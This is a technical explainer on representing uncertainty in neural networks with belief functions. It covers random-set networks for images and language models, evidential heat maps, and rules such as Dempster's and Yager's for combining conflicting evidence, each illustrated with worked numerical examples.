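A single score for a photograph doesn't show which part caused the uncertainty. In *Visualizing Uncertainty*, Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) turn the vacuity and dissonance scores into heat maps. They use an existing technique to estimate how much each pixel contributed to the output for each class, then rescale these contributions to between 0 and 1. For the vacuity map, they multiply each class's contributions by its belief, add the results at each pixel and subtract the sum from 1. The dissonance map includes only classes with a belief above 0.1. For each pair of these classes, a pixel scores highly if it contributed strongly and about equally to both.

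For one CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat, the network's belief was 0.35 for cat and 0.37 for dog, with an ignorance mass of 0.28 and a dissonance of 0.70. The dissonance map highlighted the face and upper body, where cats and dogs share many features. Another photograph shows a parachutist near the Statue of Liberty. The training data had no class for statues, and the network assigned a belief of 0.47 to parachute and 0.33 to church, apparently because the statue resembles a spire. The ignorance mass was only 0.21, so the statue appeared mostly as conflict between familiar classes, not as the missing evidence that the usual reading predicts.

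A blank background can look like a region of ignorance in the vacuity map, because a pixel that contributed to no class gets a vacuity of 1 by construction, even if the network is certain about the photograph. Jeong and colleagues also acknowledge that the beliefs come from the whole image and that the maps only distribute them over the pixels. The maps therefore cannot show that a dog's face on its own might get a belief of 0.9 and its half-hidden body 0.3. Evaluating 50 regions separately would take 50 passes through the network.

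Jeong and colleagues tested the maps by deleting pixels in order of importance and in the reverse order, then measuring how differently the scores responded. Averaged over five data sets, the difference was 0.44 for belief, 0.17 for vacuity and 0.14 for dissonance. The belief map shows only the class with the highest belief, whereas the vacuity map subtracts the contributions of all the classes. They tested correctly classified images with the highest beliefs, and when one class has nearly all the belief, the vacuity map ranks the pixels in almost the reverse order of the belief map. The vacuity test therefore probably adds little to the belief test. The dissonance test used few images, because only five digits in the MNIST test and 33 of the brain scans had any dissonance. Jeong and colleagues also trained the networks to treat distorted images, including rotated ones, as maximally uncertain.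 The high vacuity that they report for a rotated digit 9 is therefore partly a result of this training.

### The counterpart for numbers

*Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to predicting a number. The network outputs four parameters of a distribution over the possible means and variances of the answer, and the loss penalises evidence in proportion to the size of the error. The spread of the mean serves as epistemic uncertainty and the expected variance as aleatoric uncertainty. Unlike ENNreg, the method assigns no masses to sets of values, so it produces no belief interval.

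## What changes when a network assigns belief to sets of classes?

An evidential network gives every class the same gap between belief and plausibility, so it cannot represent the evidence in a photograph that rules out the rabbit but leaves both cat and fox open. Manchingal and colleagues designed the random-set neural network, which adds outputs for selected sets of classes, such as "cat or fox". The name comes from probability theory, where a random set is a random draw whose outcome is a set, like the roll of the die with two covered faces. For a finite list of classes, a random set is the same thing as a mass function.

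The network differs from an ordinary classifier only in its last layer, labels and loss. It takes 1.91 milliseconds per image, the same as the ordinary classifier, but training takes about a third longer.

### Choosing the sets

A thousand classes have about $10^{301}$ subsets, so the designers must leave most of them out. Manchingal and colleagues keep all the single-class sets and add a fixed number of larger sets, which they call the budget. The budget is 20 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 3,000 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, so the networks have 30, 300 and 4,000 outputs.

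The budget should contain the classes that a classifier is likely to confuse. To find them, Manchingal and colleagues first run the training photographs through an ordinary trained classifier and collect the features. They then use t-SNE, a technique for drawing maps of complicated data, to place every photograph at a point in three dimensions. For each class $c$ they fit a bell-shaped distribution to its points and draw the ellipsoid $E_c$ that covers 95% of it. The score of a set $A$ is the volume that all its ellipsoids share, divided by the volume that they cover together:

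$$\mathrm{overlap}(A) = \frac{\left|\bigcap_{c \in A} E_c\right|}{\left|\bigcup_{c \in A} E_c\right|}$$

If the ellipsoids for cat and fox each have a volume of 10 and overlap by 5, they cover 15 together, so the pair scores 5/15, or 1/3. The budget includes the sets with the highest scores.

Adding a class to a set can only shrink the volume its classes share and enlarge their total volume, so no set scores higher than any smaller set it contains. The search can therefore start with pairs, go on to triples, and stop at the first size that adds nothing to the list. The search takes 2 minutes for CIFAR-10 and an hour for ImageNet, and runs once per data set.

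The budget of sets is small even compared with the number of pairs of classes. CIFAR-10 has 45 pairs and a budget of 20 sets, and ImageNet has 499,500 pairs and a budget of 3,000. The sets also depend on the layout of the t-SNE map, which need not match what people find similar. t-SNE keeps close neighbours together but can distort distances between groups. In the published CIFAR-10 predictions, {cat, truck} and {ship, bird} were among the sets that received mass.

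### Training on sets

In ordinary training, the label is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Here it is 1 for every set that contains the correct class. Suppose the classes are cat, fox and rabbit, and the budget contains one larger set, {cat, fox}. The labels are then:

| Photograph | {cat} | {fox} | {rabbit} | {cat, fox} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fox | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
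| Rabbit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each output goes through a sigmoid, a function that turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. Unlike softmax, it does so separately for each output, so the numbers need not add up to 1. The network treats output $A$ as its belief in $A$, and the main part of the loss is binary cross-entropy:

$$-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}|}\sum_{A \in \mathcal{O}} \Big[t_A \ln \mathrm{Bel}(A) + (1-t_A)\ln\big(1-\mathrm{Bel}(A)\big)\Big]$$

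Here $\mathcal{O}$ is the list of sets and $t_A$ is the label for set $A$. The loss treats each set as a separate yes-or-no question, such as "is it a cat?" or "is it a cat or a fox?" Manchingal and colleagues point out that the network has no information that its outputs stand for sets. It has to learn from the pattern of the labels, for example, that a "yes" to "cat" implies a "yes" to "cat or fox".

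The labels contain no ambiguity. The label for a photograph of a cat assigns a belief of 1 to both {cat} and {cat, fox}, which puts all the mass on {cat} and none on the pair. The network puts mass on the pair when its belief in {cat, fox} exceeds the sum of its beliefs in {cat} and {fox}. With unlimited data, however, the loss would be lowest when that belief equals the sum and the pair gets no mass.

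### From beliefs to masses

The masses follow from the beliefs by Möbius inversion. For a pair, this means subtracting the beliefs in its two members:

$$m(\{\text{cat, fox}\}) = \mathrm{Bel}(\{\text{cat, fox}\}) - \mathrm{Bel}(\{\text{cat}\}) - \mathrm{Bel}(\{\text{fox}\})$$

Since the outputs are separate, the result can be negative. Take two photographs:

| | Bel({cat}) | Bel({fox}) | Bel({rabbit}) | Bel({cat, fox}) | Mass on {cat, fox} |
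|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Photograph B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.80 | −0.10 |

The beliefs for photograph B contradict each other, because evidence of 0.60 for cat and 0.30 for fox is already evidence of 0.90 for "cat or fox". Two extra terms in the loss discourage such outputs. The first adds up the negative masses of each photograph, with the sign dropped, and averages over the batch, the group of examples that the network processes together. The second penalises masses that add up to more than 1:

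$$\max\Big(0,\; \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\sum_{A \in \mathcal{O}} m_i(A) - 1\Big)$$

where $b$ is the number of photographs in the batch and $m_i(A)$ is the mass on $A$ for photograph $i$. The formula takes the average before comparing it with 1, so a total of 1.3 for one photograph goes unpenalised if another has a total of 0.7.

Both terms are weak because Manchingal and colleagues multiply them by 0.001, the smallest weight they tried and the one that gave the highest accuracy. If photograph B shows a cat, its cross-entropy is 0.28, and the penalty for the negative mass adds only 0.0001.

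Invalid outputs therefore remain after training, and a repair step deals with them. It sets negative masses to 0 and gives whatever is left over to Θ, the set of all classes:

| | Photograph A | Photograph B, repaired |
|---|---|---|
| m({cat}) | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| m({fox}) | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| m({rabbit}) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| m({cat, fox}) | 0.30 | 0 |
| m(Θ) | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Interval for cat | [0.45, 0.81] | [0.60, 0.66] |
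| Interval for fox | [0.15, 0.51] | [0.30, 0.36] |
| Interval for rabbit | [0.04, 0.10] | [0.04, 0.10] |
| Pignistic probabilities | 0.62, 0.32, 0.06 | 0.62, 0.32, 0.06 |

The repair overrules one of the network's outputs for photograph B: the belief in "cat or fox" was 0.80 and is now 0.90.

Removing negative masses raises the total, and the repair works only if the remaining masses total at most 1. With beliefs of 0.7 in cat, 0.5 in fox and 0.9 in the pair, the mass on the pair is −0.3 and the total is 0.9. Removing the negative mass raises the total to 1.2, which leaves nothing for Θ and requires a further step.

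In one published prediction, for a rotated image of the digit 1, the belief in "1 or 2" is 0.999 and the belief in "1" is 0.924. Belief and mass are equal by definition for a single class, but the mass on "1" is only 0.556, with 0.423 on "2" and 0.020 on "1 or 9". These masses add up to about 1, so a rescaling step probably shrank them all by the same factor. In that case, the original belief in "2" was about 0.70 and the original mass on "1 or 2" was about −0.63, which was apparently set to zero before rescaling. The network's clearest output was that the digit is a 1 or a 2, but the final masses give "1" an interval of roughly [0.56, 0.58], as if the odds between the two digits were well known.

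Manchingal and colleagues also tried a version that cannot produce invalid masses. It applies softmax to the masses, computes the beliefs from the result and adds a second cross-entropy term for these beliefs. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about one percentage point lower, at 92.5%.

### What the sets add

Photographs A and B have the same pignistic probabilities, but the gap between belief and plausibility for cat is 0.36 in A and 0.06 in B. Within A, cat and fox have wide intervals and rabbit has a narrow one, because most of the undecided mass is on a set that excludes rabbit. In the extreme case of a photograph with a mass of 0.95 on {cat, fox} and 0.05 on Θ, cat and fox both get the interval [0, 1], and rabbit gets [0, 0.05].

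Denœux interprets a softmax classifier as also assigning mass to sets of classes, but those masses depend on how one splits the bias among the features, and training does not determine that split. In a random-set network, each belief has its own output and its own label, so the loss depends on it directly.

The network can assign mass only to the sets of classes in its budget. If a photograph could show a fox or a rabbit, and {fox, rabbit} is not in the budget, the undecided mass has to go to Θ, the set of all classes. This also raises the plausibility of "cat", even if nothing in the photograph resembles one.

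A blurred photograph of a cat from the CIFAR-10 test set shows both the advantage and the limitation of assigning belief to sets. The largest mass, 0.31, is on {deer}, followed by 0.18 on {cat, truck}, 0.10 on {dog, bird} and 0.10 on {horse, bird}. The pignistic probabilities are 0.33 for deer and 0.22 for cat, so the prediction is wrong, but its low probability shows the uncertainty. However, it is hard to see what in a photograph would be evidence for "cat or truck". The network may have assigned mass to {cat, truck} only because it was the available set that contained cat.

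Using more sets of classes does not always make a network more accurate. Manchingal and colleagues found that a network trained with all 1,024 subsets of the CIFAR-10 classes was slightly less accurate than one with 30 outputs (92.7% against 93.5%), which they attribute to the difficulty of learning so many outputs. On the same test photographs, the average gap between belief and plausibility was 0.048 with all the subsets and 0.007 with 30 outputs. Since both networks had the same training data, the width of the gap depends partly on which sets the designer chooses.

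The network has no output for Θ. Θ gets the mass left over from the other sets, so its mass is high when all the sigmoids are low. No term in the loss trains the sigmoids to be low on unfamiliar photographs. Scaling an input up without limit, as in the theorem by Hein and colleagues, drives belief toward 1 for every class whose score keeps rising.

The method changes only the last layer, so it suits many kinds of classifier. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* applies it to recognising weather conditions for autonomous racing cars. Manchingal and colleagues also added a random-set layer to the language model BERT and trained it to sort BBC news articles into five categories. Five classes have only 30 subsets apart from the empty set and Θ, so that network needs no budget.

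### Tokens as classes

A language model is also a classifier. At each step it chooses the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. *Random-Set Large Language Models* (Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) extends the method to this case. In its example, a model completes "Joe likes to play" with probabilities of 0.5 for "baseball" and 0.5 for "basketball". These probabilities could mean that Joe likes both sports equally or that the model lacks the information to choose. In the first case, each sport has a belief of 0.5. In the second, each sport has a belief of 0 and the pair has a belief of 1.

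The vocabulary of Llama 2, one of the models they adapted, has 32,000 tokens and therefore more than 500 million pairs, so they choose the sets differently. They take each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model, and group similar embeddings by hierarchical clustering, which merges the closest groups step by step. They stop at 8,000 clusters, which together with the 32,000 single tokens make 40,000 outputs. The clusters include [cattle, sheep], [shame, pity] and [maintain, retain, maintained, retained]. Most have between two and four tokens, and the largest has 162, mainly punctuation marks and symbols.

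This clustering puts each token in exactly one cluster, so a token's gap is the mass on its cluster plus the mass on Θ. The sports example works only if "baseball" and "basketball" are in the same cluster. Otherwise, the model can leave the choice between them open only by assigning mass to Θ, which contains the entire vocabulary.

The clusters also affect how masses are computed from beliefs. Möbius inversion needs the belief in every smaller set. The image network's budget includes these sets, because a smaller set never has a lower overlap score than a larger set that contains it, so barring ties it enters the budget first. A cluster of three tokens, however, comes without its pairs. If the beliefs in the three tokens are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the belief in the cluster is 0.9, the inversion formula without the pairs gives the cluster an impossible mass of 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5. Mubashar and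 colleagues instead subtract the masses of the smaller sets from the belief, which gives 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

The researchers adapted three existing models, Llama 2 and Mistral (7 billion parameters each) and the smaller Phi-2, by replacing the last layer and fine-tuning for five passes through the training data. Fine-tuning changed the rest of the model only through LoRA adapters, small matrices added to each layer. For comparison, they fine-tuned the standard models in the same way. They tested the models on CoQA and OBQA. In CoQA, the model answers questions about a story in its own words, and the score is how close its answer is to the reference answer, measured by cosine similarity (maximum 1). OBQA consists of multiple-choice science questions that come with a helpful fact.

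| Model | CoQA similarity, standard | CoQA similarity, random-set | OBQA accuracy, standard | OBQA accuracy, random-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 83.2% | 89.6% |
| Mistral | 0.67 | 0.72 | 91.6% | 93.0% |
| Phi-2 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 87.6% | 91.8% |

Mistral also improved from 0.56 to 0.60 on XSum, a one-line summarisation task. All the differences favour the random-set models, but some are small. OBQA has 500 test questions, so Mistral's gain amounts to seven more correct answers. On CoQA, the random-set version of Llama 2 scored 0.67 with 2,000 clusters, 0.68 with 4,000, 0.71 with 8,000 and 0.66 with 16,000. Choosing 8,000 clusters thus made more difference than switching from the standard model, which scored 0.69. CoQA's validation questions also served as the test set, so there was apparently no separate data for choosing the number of clusters.

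To test whether the gap reveals ignorance, Mubashar and colleagues gave Llama 2 questions that did not fit. In CoQA they replaced the question with one from another sample, and in OBQA they replaced the answer options with random ones. They compared the random-set model's average gap with the entropy of the standard model's probabilities:

| | CoQA, matching | CoQA, mismatched | OBQA, matching | OBQA, mismatched |
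|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, entropy | 0.39 ± 0.45 | 0.90 ± 0.80 | 0.75 ± 0.59 | 1.10 ± 0.93 |
| Random-set model, gap | 0.13 ± 0.13 | 0.28 ± 0.21 | 0.00 ± 0.04 | 0.02 ± 0.08 |

Entropy and the gap between belief and plausibility both rise when the question does not fit, and they separate the cases about equally well. The difference on CoQA is roughly 0.8 standard deviations for entropy and 0.9 for the gap, and on OBQA it is about 0.45 and 0.3. The average gap on OBQA was almost 0 even when the options were random, so a user would have seen a narrow interval around an answer to a question that made no sense. Mubashar and colleagues suggest that using more sets could help, since 8,000 is a tiny share of the possible ones. They did not compare their models with other methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty, most of which, they say, change the prompt or run the model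 several times.

### Class hierarchies

Many lists of classes form a hierarchy, which the random-set network does not use. A photograph that shows either a maple or an oak certainly shows a tree, but separate outputs for species and for groups may contradict each other. *A Neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification* (Kilicdere, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2026) uses two sets of outputs, one for fine classes such as rose and tulip and one for coarse classes such as flower. The sets of fine classes again come from clusters in the feature space. Each is matched to a set of coarse classes, so {rose, tulip} becomes {flower} and {maple, rose} becomes {tree, flower}.

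A new term in the loss rewards agreement between the two levels. For a fine set $A$ and a coarse set $B$, the agreement is

$$s(A,B) = w(A)\,w(B)\,\kappa(A,B)\;T\big(m(A),\,\mu(m(B))\big)$$

where $\kappa(A,B)$ is not the conflict of Dempster's rule but the share of $A$'s coarse classes that are in $B$. It is 1 for {rose, tulip} and {flower}, and 1/2 for {maple, rose} and {tree}. $T$ is a fuzzy-logic version of "and", such as the product or the smaller of the two values. The function $\mu$ turns the coarse mass into a degree of membership, because Kilicdere and colleagues regard a coarse class like "flower" as a vague concept that some photographs fit better than others. The weights $w$ are proportional to one over the square root of the set's size, so mass on a pair earns about 0.7 times as much as the same mass on a single class. The new term therefore favours single classes over sets,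 and with them narrower gaps.

At test time, a further rule changes the coarse label to match the fine one if the fine prediction is confident and its coarse class has a low probability. Kilicdere and colleagues tested the system on CIFAR-100 and on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals:

| Data set | Model | Fine accuracy | Agreement between levels | Fine calibration error |
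|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax | 0.857 | 0.962 | 0.011 |
| CIFAR-100 | Random-set | 0.849 | 0.966 | 0.115 |
| CIFAR-100 | Random-set with hierarchy | 0.858–0.860 | 0.973–0.979 | 0.044–0.048 |
| iNaturalist | Softmax | 0.790 | 0.980 | 0.034 |
| iNaturalist | Random-set | 0.796 | 0.985 | 0.126 |
| iNaturalist | Random-set with hierarchy | 0.820–0.851 | 0.991–0.994 | 0.067–0.092 |

The ranges cover different choices of $T$, $\mu$ and the thresholds. The hierarchy raised fine accuracy on iNaturalist by three to six percentage points and improved the agreement between levels on both data sets. The paper describes the fine calibration on iNaturalist as improved, but the error is lower only than that of the plain random-set network and is two to three times that of softmax. The probabilities also became much sharper. Their average entropy on iNaturalist fell from 0.59 for softmax to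 about 0.1, which fits a loss that rewards mass on single classes more heavily. All these measures use the predicted labels or the pignistic probabilities, so they do not test the width of the intervals.

The paper also applies the inversion formula only to the sets in its budget. As in the token example, the budget may include a cluster without all its subsets, so some of the masses may be wrong in the same way as the 1.5.

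### Generated images

*Epistemic Generative Adversarial Networks* (Mubashar and Cuzzolin, 2026) applies belief functions to image generation. A generative adversarial network consists of a generator, which makes images, and a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator often ends up making only a few kinds of image that fool the discriminator. Mubashar and Cuzzolin's discriminator outputs separate beliefs in "real" and "fake" and assigns the remaining mass to Θ, the set containing both. This ignorance mass is the gap between belief and plausibility for each answer. They expect the generator to learn more from a discriminator that can assign mass to ignorance when an image is ambiguous.

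The discriminator's loss does not directly reward ignorance mass. It scores the same yes-or-no questions as the random-set loss and adds a penalty if the beliefs in "real" and "generated" total more than 1. For a kind of image that is equally often real and generated, the loss is lowest when both beliefs are 0.5, which leaves no ignorance mass.

The generator changes too. For each region of an intermediate image, it outputs a Dirichlet distribution with three parameters, from which it draws an interval of values. A second stage turns the map of intervals into the finished image. The width of each interval is meant to represent the uncertainty in that region.

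Mubashar and Cuzzolin compared their system with DCGAN, a standard design from 2015, on images of 64 by 64 pixels. The Fréchet distance, which measures how far the generated images are from real ones, fell from 18.5 with DCGAN to 17.3 with their system on photographs of celebrities, from 25.9 to 24.1 on CIFAR-10 and from 33.8 to 29.1 on photographs of food. Diversity rose on all three, for example from 12.8 to 13.8 on the food photographs, where the training images score 16.3. Training took about 1.5% longer. These are modest gains over an old baseline after only five passes through the data. Both scores measure the quality and variety of the images, so they don't show whether the intervals are widest where the generator has learned least.

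## What should happen when sources of evidence contradict each other?

Rules for combining evidence differ mainly in what they do with the conflict, κ, which is the mass that two sources assign to incompatible answers. The prototype networks and Denœux's reading of softmax both use Dempster's rule, which discards this mass. Other rules keep it, and one adds it to the ignorance mass, which widens the gap between belief and plausibility. For the same two sources, the gap can be 0.05 under one rule and 0.82 under another.

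### Two doctors and a brain tumour

Zadeh attacked the rescaling in a 1984 review of Shafer's book, using an example that Sentz and Ferson (2002) retell in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*. A patient with neurological symptoms sees two doctors. One gives meningitis a mass of 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The other gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The doctors' diagnoses agree only on the tumour, and the product of the two tumour masses is 0.0001, so the conflict κ is 0.9999. Dempster's rule divides 0.0001 by 1 − κ, which gives the tumour a belief of 1 even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

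The result would be the same if each doctor had given the tumour one chance in a million. Bayesians would also be left with only the tumour, without using belief functions, because with independent evidence and equal starting odds they multiply the two doctors' probabilities and rescale them.

Daniel, in *Several Notes on Belief Combination*, defends the conclusion that the patient has a tumour. One doctor's masses give concussion a plausibility of 0 and the other's give meningitis a plausibility of 0, so if both doctors are reliable and their evidence is independent, the tumour is the only diagnosis left. However, doctors rarely mean that a disease is impossible, and a small change in the masses removes the paradox. In Daniel's example, one doctor assigns 0.89 to concussion, 0.01 to tumour and 0.10 to Θ, the set of all three diagnoses. The other assigns 0.80 to meningitis, 0.01 to tumour,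 0.05 to "meningitis or tumour" and 0.14 to Θ. Dempster's rule then gives concussion 0.55, meningitis 0.35 and the tumour 0.01.

### Doubting the sources first

Discounting, which moves part of an unreliable source's mass to Θ, makes this kind of change systematically. If both of Zadeh's doctors have the same reliability, Dempster's rule gives:

| Reliability of each doctor | m(meningitis) | m(concussion) | m(tumour) | m(Θ) |
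|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.0005 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Allowing a one-in-a-thousand chance that each doctor is unreliable lowers the belief in a tumour from 100% to 6%. Sentz and Ferson note that Dempster's rule is not continuous, so nearly identical inputs can produce very different outputs.

Discounting requires knowing how reliable the sources are, preferably before they disagree. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects to choosing the discount afterwards to repair an awkward result. Discounting also hides the conflict between sources. At a reliability of 0.99, the interval for meningitis is [0.490, 0.495], which looks like strong evidence that the odds are even.

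Another reply changes the question that the doctors answer. *Zadeh Example*, from the R package dst, follows an argument by Rolf Haenni. It treats each doctor as having considered only two diseases and assumes that at least one doctor is right. The masses then go to unions of the two diagnoses instead of intersections. "Meningitis or concussion" gets 0.98, and the tumour's interval is [0.0001, 0.02]. This seems much closer to what a sensible colleague would conclude.

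Combining by unions is called the disjunctive rule. Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, explains that it applies when at least one source is reliable but nobody knows which. The rule's weakness is that it does not increase belief when sources agree. If two sources each put 0.5 on the same class and 0.5 on Θ, their combined belief in that class is 0.25, lower than either source's own, whereas Dempster's rule gives 0.75.

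### Leaving the conflict on the empty set

Smets's transferable belief model doesn't rescale the combined masses. The conflict stays on the empty set, so combining the diagnoses of Zadeh's doctors puts 0.9999 on the empty set and 0.0001 on the tumour. Smets interpreted the mass on the empty set as a sign that the true answer might be missing from the frame, for example because the patient has a fourth disease.

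The alarm is hard to use in a system with many sources, because mass that reaches the empty set never leaves it. Suppose every source puts 0.8 on cat, 0.1 on fox and 0.1 on Θ. Combining two of them leaves 0.16 on the empty set, combining ten leaves 0.65 and combining twenty leaves 0.88, although every source favours the cat. *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm* identifies this as the main defect, because a user cannot tell a real contradiction from the effect of combining many sources.

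The mass on the empty set, κ, is also a poor measure of disagreement. Martin writes in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* that it "is not really a conflict". Two sources that both put 0.5 on cat and 0.5 on fox agree completely, but their κ is 0.5.

Smets's model only postpones the problem, because it rescales the masses before calculating the pignistic probabilities used to make a decision. For Zadeh's patient, the decision would still be a brain tumour.

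### Turning the conflict into ignorance

Ronald Yager's rule, from 1987, computes the same products as Dempster's and moves the conflict to Θ. Consider again the lesion whose colour puts 0.9 on malignant and whose border puts 0.9 on benign, each leaving 0.1 on Θ. The three rules give:

| Rule | m(malignant) | m(benign) | m(Θ) | m(∅) | Interval for malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0 | [0.47, 0.53] |
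| Smets | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | [0.09, 0.10] |
| Yager | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0 | [0.09, 0.91] |

Under Dempster's rule the gap is smaller than the 0.1 that each source had alone, so contradictory evidence has reduced the apparent ignorance. Berlenko and Krinkin (2026), in *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule*, prove that this always happens in robot maps whose cells are either occupied or free. The combined ignorance mass is

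$$m_{12}(\Theta) = m_1(\Theta)\,\frac{m_2(\Theta)}{1-\kappa}$$

Under Dempster's rule, the combined ignorance mass is the first source's mass on Θ multiplied by m₂(Θ)/(1 − κ), where m₂(Θ) is the second source's mass on Θ and κ is the conflict between the sources. Mass on Θ is compatible with everything, so all of m₂(Θ) counts toward 1 − κ, and any informative source adds a little more, which makes the fraction less than 1. If a pedestrian walks through a cell that the robot had mapped as free, the new readings contradict the old ones, but the ignorance mass goes down.

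Yager's rule reacts to the contradiction, but it makes contradictory sources look like weak ones. If the colour put only 0.1 on malignant and the border only 0.1 on benign, the conflict κ would be 0.01. Yager's rule would then give 0.09 to malignant, 0.09 to benign and 0.82 to "either", the same masses as for the two strong sources. Dempster's rule distinguishes the two pairs, with a gap of 0.82 for the weak one and 0.05 for the strong one. The gap under Yager's rule doesn't show whether evidence is missing or contradictory, unless a program also stores κ separately.

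Yager's rule also discards information on which the sources agree. Both of Zadeh's doctors consider a tumour very unlikely, but with 0.9999 of the mass on Θ, the tumour's plausibility is 1. The pignistic probability is about 1/3 for each of the three diseases, and slightly higher for the tumour than for the other two. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) moves conflict to chosen groups of classes instead, on the grounds that such results don't help with decisions.

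The order in which one combines the sources matters too, because Yager's rule is not associative. Suppose that the lesion's texture is a third source, with 0.9 on malignant and 0.1 on Θ:

| Rule and order | m(malignant) | m(benign) | m(Θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yager: colour and border, then texture | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Yager: colour and texture, then border | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Dempster, any order | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

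In the first row, the conflict between colour and border has already become ignorance when the texture is added, so the border evidence no longer counts against malignant. Yager avoids this by storing the conflict separately and moving it to Θ only after the last source. Sentz and Ferson call such a rule quasi-associative. It gives the second row whatever the order of the sources, so one strongly conflicting source is enough to hold the belief in malignant at 0.10 when two others support it.

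Didier Dubois and Henri Prade proposed a rule that assigns the product of two sources' masses to the union of their sets if the sets don't overlap, and to the intersection if they do. In Zadeh's example, this puts 0.98 on "meningitis or concussion". *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* applies the rule to a milder version of the example, with masses of 0.9 and 0.1, and finds the result more informative than Smets's or Yager's. But the rule needs masses on pairs of classes. A network that assigns mass only to single classes and the full set Θ must put the conflict on Θ, divide it among the classes or discard it.

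Some methods make the share of conflict assigned to Θ adjustable. *EvidentialRAG* (2026), which combines passages that a language model has retrieved, sets this share with a parameter λ, from none at 0 to all at 1. The width of the gap between belief and plausibility therefore depends explicitly on λ.

### Conflict and gradients

*Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers*, by Antonin Sulc (October 2026), gives a different reason for preferring Yager's rule. A network learns from gradients, which measure how much a small change in one number changes another, and Dempster's rule can make them very large. Let $q(A)$ be the sum of the products that fall on $A$ before rescaling. The quotient rule gives

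$$\frac{\partial m_{12}(A)}{\partial m_1(B)} = \frac{1}{1-\kappa}\,\frac{\partial q(A)}{\partial m_1(B)} + \frac{q(A)}{(1-\kappa)^2}\,\frac{\partial \kappa}{\partial m_1(B)}$$

Both terms have 1 − κ in the denominator, so they can grow without limit as the sources approach total contradiction. The second term has it squared, but $q(A)$ can never exceed 1 − κ and so cancels one of the two factors. If two sources put equal mass on different classes, the largest derivative is exactly 1/(1 − κ). It is 1.33 at a conflict of 0.25, 5.3 for the lesion's colour and border, and about 5,000 at a conflict of 0.9998. The same sensitivity made the tumour drop from certainty to 6% after a tiny discount.

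Yager's rule has no denominator. If one source is fixed, each combined mass is a weighted sum of the other source's masses, with weights between 0 and 1. Its derivative with respect to any of those masses therefore cannot exceed 1, however strong the conflict.

Sulc checked this on 200 random pairs of mass functions with an average conflict of 0.75. Gradients were about seven times as large under Dempster's rule as under Yager's (1.52 against 0.21). The practical effect is less clear. The average conflict on CIFAR-10 test images was only 0.022, which makes the factor 1/(1 − κ) 1.02. Both versions trained to 94.3% accuracy, although with Dempster's rule Sulc had to stop 1 − κ from falling below $10^{-8}$. The advantage of Yager's rule is probably greatest early in training or with sources that often disagree.

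### Three heads and fifty annotators

Sulc's network has one shared image encoder and three evidence heads, which produce masses as in evidential deep learning. The network discounts the second and third heads by learned reliabilities, then combines all three with Yager's rule. The loss rewards belief in the correct class and slightly penalises the ignorance mass.

To test whether the ignorance mass is meaningful, Sulc compared it with disagreement among people, using CIFAR-10H, which contains labels from 50 annotators for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The network trained on ordinary single labels and never saw the annotators' labels. The rank correlation between the ignorance mass and the annotators' disagreement was 0.278 with Yager's rule and 0.263 with Dempster's, where 1 means the two scores put the images in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The uncertainty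 ranges of the two figures overlapped, so the rules ordered the images about equally well, and neither correlation is strong.

The size of the ignorance mass differed far more, averaging 0.044 under Yager's rule and 0.005 under Dempster's on the tenth of the images with the most disagreement. Sulc concludes that only Yager's version can be read as an amount of ignorance without recalibration. But 0.044 is still small for photographs that people label differently, and a user who took it literally would think the network had almost all the information it needed.

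Sulc repeated the test on ChaosNLI, a collection of 1,514 sentence pairs for which 100 people judged how one sentence bears on the other. The ignorance mass had a rank correlation of 0.346 with their disagreement. It averaged 0.076 on the quarter of pairs with the most disagreement and 0.036 on the quarter with the least. The entropy of ordinary softmax probabilities correlated more strongly with disagreement, at 0.390. The results on human disagreement all come from a single training run.

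A gap between belief and plausibility that follows human disagreement isn't a clean measure of epistemic uncertainty, because human disagreement is closer to ambiguity than to missing data. If 50 people look at a small, blurry photograph and half choose "cat" and half "dog", asking another 50 will not settle the matter, and neither would more training photographs of the same quality.

Sulc attributes the wider gap on ambiguous images to conflict between the heads, which disagree more on such images. But the gap can widen even when the heads agree. Suppose two heads both put 0.48 on cat, 0.48 on dog and 0.04 on Θ. Their conflict κ is 0.46, so Yager's rule raises the ignorance mass from 0.04 to 0.46, although the heads are identical and each has plenty of evidence. Adding a third identical head lowers it to 0.28. Dempster's rule gives an ignorance mass of 0.003 for two heads. Yager's rule therefore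 counts ambiguity as ignorance, although each head correctly represented it as nearly even odds. The width of the gap also depends on the number of heads.

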